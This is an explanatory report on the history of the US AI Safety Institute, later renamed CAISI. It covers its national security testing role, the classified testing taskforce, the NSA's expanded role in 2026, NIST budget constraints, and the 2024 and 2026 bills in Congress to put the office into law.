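In December 2025, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety", and the stated purpose was now to improve the science of evaluation.

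The change suited the Trump administration, which had renamed its own institute in the same way. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's narrower technical purpose probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

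The 2024 risk statement had called for connecting assessments to real-world harms. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members were still debating after San Diego the basic question of whether evaluators should use "risk models" (theories of how a measured ability could lead to harm).

The network made more progress on the pilot's own subject. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which covers both of the pilot's disagreements. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way, which would have removed one of the two causes of the GSM8K gap. They may adapt prompts to a model when they want its best performance, as US AISI did on SQuAD2.0, but should tune them on separate questions.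 The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

The guidance formally excludes tests of agents and safeguards, uplift studies, and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover much of what US AISI and UK AISI did with Sonnet and o1. Members met in Seoul that summer and planned to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

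### The October 2024 memorandum

At home, US AISI's role in national security came from a memorandum that President Biden signed on October 24, 2024. The memorandum made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing (White House, 2024). The institute would lead unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. Other agencies had to share the results of their own safety tests with US AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, US AISI would normally pass the finding and any advice to the developer.

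| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop rapid classified tests of cyber abilities |
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risks |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | US AISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | US AISI | Issue guidance on managing the risks of dual-use models |
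| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | US AISI | Develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning |
| May 22, 2025 (210 days) | US AISI, Energy and Homeland Security | Plan future classified tests of chemical and biological risks |
| July 21, 2025 (270 days), then yearly | US AISI | Report to the president on test findings, safeguards and the quality of the methods |

Some of this work was already under way. FedScoop noted that the duty to test two models followed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Sonnet had gone on sale two days before Biden signed, so only the o1 test, of the two published, clearly counts toward this duty. US AISI issued its second draft on misuse in January 2025, well before the April deadline, but no final version. The annual reports were to go to the president through the national security adviser and did not have to be published.

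### Why a civilian office needed secrets

US AISI announced TRAINS on November 20, the day the San Francisco meeting opened. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it and the first members came from

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief digital and AI office;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
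- Homeland Security and its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and
- the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce would cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members planned to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises.

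A tester grading a model's answer about nuclear weapon design has to know the right answer, and US law restricts who may know it. Even the questions can reveal which details the government considers important. The NSA likewise knows things about foreign hackers that a public benchmark cannot include. The civilian institute needed the agencies that had this knowledge, and they needed its relationships with the companies and its expertise in measurement. Specialists from the NSA and CISA gave the institute this kind of help when they read transcripts of o1's cyber tests.

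The public has seen little of the taskforce's work. Secrecy is defensible because a detailed report on a model's knowledge of weapons could help people trying to build them. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the taskforce is productive. The government could publish the number of models tested, the agencies involved and the broad methods without revealing much. In May 2026 NIST gave a total for CAISI's evaluations but did not say how many involved the taskforce. By then, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

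### The NSA's larger role in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that moved part of this work toward the NSA. It gave NIST, CISA, the White House science office and others 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers to give it access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Under Biden's memorandum, the NSA's classified tests had complemented the civilian institute's work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might still build on CAISI's evaluations.

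The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff, check the NSA's work. This would answer the usual argument for secrecy, because the reviewers would not need to publish what they saw.

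CAISI's results may also have become harder to see. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials had told the center to halt publication while the government implemented the order. The story warrants caution because it also claims that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, when NIST had said only that CAISI had completed them. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that in August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing program.

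The White House later formed a separate AI task force without CISA, one of the original members of TRAINS. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts had warned the omission could hinder the task force's work with critical infrastructure operators.

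## Money, legal status and the attempts to put the institute into law

Congress normally passes two kinds of law for a federal office. An authorization establishes the office, sets its duties and may cap its funding. An appropriation provides the money for one fiscal year (FY), which starts on October 1 of the preceding calendar year. In 2024 US AISI had no authorization, and its money came from a research budget that Congress had just cut. Committees in both chambers approved bills that year to give the institute a legal basis, and a House committee approved another in 2026. None had become law by early December 2026.

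### Ten million dollars from a smaller budget

NIST's total budget fell about 10%, from $1,627.3 million in FY2023 to $1,460.0 million in FY2024. The total includes money that NIST passes on to projects at outside institutions, which members of Congress choose. The table below shows these projects separately, with figures grouped from NIST's *FY 2025*, a summary of the president's budget request.

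| $ million | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| NIST buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Outside projects chosen by Congress | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 |

Excluding the outside projects, the cut was about 6%. Research funding fell by $33.3 million, or just under 4%, while funding for buildings fell by almost a third.

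US AISI's share came from the research line. According to Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, the agency would "reprogram" up to $10 million of the remaining $857 million, which means moving money already appropriated for other work. If NIST moved the full amount, the rest of its research lost

$890.5 million − ($857.2 million − $10 million) = $43.3 million,

a cut of 4.9% instead of 3.7%. An extra $10 million from Congress would have left the other programs no worse off. As it was, every dollar for the institute came from another part of the agency, and "up to" set a maximum but no minimum. NIST also planned to keep a long list of subjects at their 2023 funding levels, including quantum information, cybersecurity and forensic science, so the savings had to come from whatever was not on the list.

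In May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee how the wider cut had affected the agency. NIST had frozen hiring, reduced its number of students and postdocs, and pared back some programs (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's work on AI but worried that new duties would draw attention away from its core programs.

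Building repairs also competed for NIST's money. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, estimated that about 63% of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards for acceptable condition. They reported delays to important work and serious damage to costly equipment. The maintenance backlog exceeded $1 billion. Of the $87.8 million available in FY2024, recurring costs took $54.6 million, which left $33.2 million for everything else. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 30 years, even if no new repairs were needed.

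### More money, once

In July 2024 US AISI received another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (Nihill and Alder, 2024) reports a combined award of $13.8 million to the Commerce and Energy departments. The $10 million could have doubled the institute's money for the year, but it was a one-time investment. That made it easier to spend on computing time than on permanent scientists, who also need salaries in later years.

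The Biden administration's request for FY2025 was meant to provide steadier funding. It would have raised NIST's total by only 2.6%, but because it included no outside projects, the agency's own budget would have grown by nearly 30%. AI research, standards and testing would have received an additional $47.7 million, about 40% of the increase for research. NIST's summary did not divide this money between US AISI and other work under the executive order.

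In an April 2024 letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped organize, more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked Congress to provide this increase. The signatories included Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and MIRI, which seldom agree about AI policy. Senate appropriators supported the full request for NIST, but the House proposal was $83.5 million lower, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In March 2025 Congress gave up on a regular budget and extended funding for the rest of the fiscal year, mostly at 2024 levels and without the AI increase.

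Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put the American office's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The US office could also borrow specialists from the NSA and other agencies. Its budget does not show this help, which is unlikely to make up for an eightfold difference.

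### Why the office was exposed

The Commerce Department created US AISI by administrative decision, to carry out work that President Biden's 2023 executive order had assigned to the department. Without Congress's approval, a later president could revoke the order, and a later Commerce secretary could rename the office, change its mission or close it.

In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order". The news site MeriTalk wrote that the institute's existence beyond that year was in some doubt unless Congress acted.

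Revoking the order would not by itself abolish the institute, because NIST had its own authority to work on AI under a 2020 law. But revocation would remove many of the institute's assignments and much of its political support. If Congress had authorized the institute in law, a hostile administration would have had to persuade Congress to repeal that law, or leave the institute in place and neglect it. Authorization would not have guaranteed any money, since Congress can authorize a sum and then appropriate less.

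### The Senate bill

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April 2024 with one more senator from each party. By the end of the year the bill had nine sponsors, including the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

The bill would have established the AI Safety Institute at NIST to develop measurement science, voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* also lists provisions for testing facilities shared with the national laboratories, prize competitions, public datasets and an alliance with other democracies on AI standards. The summary gives no funding figure for the institute.

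On July 29, more than 45 technology organizations urged the committee to pass the bill. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among those that endorsed it that week. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 31.

MeriTalk reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the bill would give legal standing to a "radical" institute controlled by political appointees and people from large technology companies. Kelly had come from the White House, and OpenAI's former head of alignment ran the technical work. But the institute was part of a nonpartisan measurement agency, and its guidelines were voluntary. Cruz also opposed NIST's attention to misinformation and social bias, which US AISI's guidance on misuse did not cover. The committee rejected several of his amendments but accepted one against federal guidance on race and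 sex in AI policy.

### The House bill and the argument over $10 million

The House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), was narrower. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in September, with Lucas and the Democrats Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren as cosponsors. It would have turned the institute into a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, supported by a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups. A Republican spokesperson told FedScoop that the House had left out the Senate's additional programs because they already fell under NIST's core activities.

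The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have let the center evaluate AI systems, study how to measure their reliability and security, help write voluntary standards and work with allied countries. The center could not have made a company share data, and the bill gave no agency new regulatory power. No federal, state or local agency could have used information that a company supplied for this work to regulate that company. If a test had revealed a dangerous ability, the government would therefore have needed separate evidence to act against the developer. The law would have expired after six years.

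These terms made the bill easy for companies to support. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Scale AI and several advocacy groups among the bill's endorsers.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on September 11, but its members disagreed about funding. The bill authorized $10 million for FY2025 only. Lofgren said this "significantly underfunds the activities" in the bill, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the figure so that Congress could provide more, noting that Britain and Canada were spending larger sums. Lucas answered that an authorization without a figure would be a blank check, and Stevens withdrew the amendment.

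Lucas also argued that $10 million was twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work in FY2024. This seems inconsistent with NIST's plan to move up to $10 million to US AISI alone that year. *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports a more plausible version of his argument, that the sum matched the institute's existing funding. It did, but Lofgren and Stevens considered that funding inadequate.

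Lofgren was also disappointed by the new name, which she feared would cause confusion at home and abroad.

### How the 2024 bills ended

The two bills were compatible enough to combine, but there was little time, and they needed some corrections. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute prepared that November, noted that the Senate text told "the Director" to establish the institute without saying which director. Elsewhere in the bill, "Director" meant the head of the National Science Foundation.

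In October, more than 60 companies and organizations signed a letter asking congressional leaders to authorize the institute before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organized the letter. Supporters hoped to attach the legislation to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, resisted, and the defense bill went ahead without the legislation, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

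Cantwell reported the Senate bill on December 18, the day the Senate passed the defense bill. Neither AI bill received a vote in its full chamber, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Industry had broadly supported the bills, but they were a low priority for congressional leaders, and a few determined opponents could keep them out of the defense bill, the only one certain to pass.

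### A new mission and the same $10 million

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and Kelly left the next month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a mission centered on American competitiveness. It would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies. Axios described the change as a move away from safety and toward rapid growth.

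The new administration dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the testing, which by 2026 extended to models from five American companies. But for FY2026 Congress provided up to $10 million, the same amount that NIST could move to US AISI two years earlier and worth less after inflation.

### Reporting to the White House

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the office and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then also became the office's acting director. By October the office had changed its name to CAISSI, in line with Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence".

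That month the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had made the move necessary.

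The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change, but the exact arrangement remains unclear.

Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings that displease technology companies. NIST's value as a tester depends largely on its reputation for neutrality, and a company's rivals have less reason to trust a result that has passed through a political office. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. This argument has some force, since independence had brought neither. But officials who gain influence over policy may lose the freedom to publish unwelcome results.

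In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The halt seems to cover test results rather than all of its work, because CAISI released draft guidance on uplift studies in late November. Withholding a result can be justified, for example if it would show attackers which model to use. But in 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published long reports on Sonnet and o1 within weeks of the models' release. People outside the government could find the inconsistent scores in those reports, which they cannot do when an evaluation is unpublished.

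### The 2026 bills

Cantwell, Young and two of their original cosponsors reintroduced the Senate bill in February 2026, with CAISI in place of the safety institute. Cruz, who had helped stop the earlier version, now chaired the Commerce Committee.

The House bill advanced further, with the Science Committee voting 29–0 on June 25 for Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee took up and then amended, differs from the 2024 bill in several ways.

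| Subject | House bill of 2024 | House bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding authorized | $10 million, FY2025 only | $20 million a year, FY2027–2032 |
| Testing | Evaluations of AI systems in general | Also voluntary agreements for classified tests, and assessments of models from adversary countries |
| Company information | No use in regulating the company | The same, and no publication without the company's consent |
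| Scientific integrity | Confidential and anonymous ways to report violations | NIST's internal review of publications, where practicable |
| Regulatory power | None | None |
| Expiry | After six years | After five years |

Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for so many duties and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, more than the budget the Associated Press implied for the British institute. He withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's new chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase and promised to work on the amount later. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit of 15 on the technical experts the center could hire outside the normal rules on appointments and pay. That limit could matter as much as the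 budget, because the center competes with AI companies for staff.

Members added some duties by voice vote. One amendment concerned standards for AI agents, and another would have the center track AI systems that do AI research on their own, according to the House Science Committee.

The bill would address concerns about the office's existence better than concerns about its independence. It would place the center within NIST, require the Commerce secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, and require annual reports to Congress. The director could send advice directly to the White House. But the director "may" publish evaluations and would not be required to, so the lack of published evaluations in 2026 could continue under the new law.

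The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. In June, Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would combine a legal basis for the center with limits on many state AI laws. This could establish the center in law as part of a larger deal, or it could link the center to a much more divisive issue.

Funding for FY2027 was also unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated November 12, and the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the NIST research the committee supports. Congress had until December 11 to agree on a budget or extend existing funding. Sponsors of the authorization bills would have to reintroduce them if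 they did not pass before the Congress ended on January 3, 2027.
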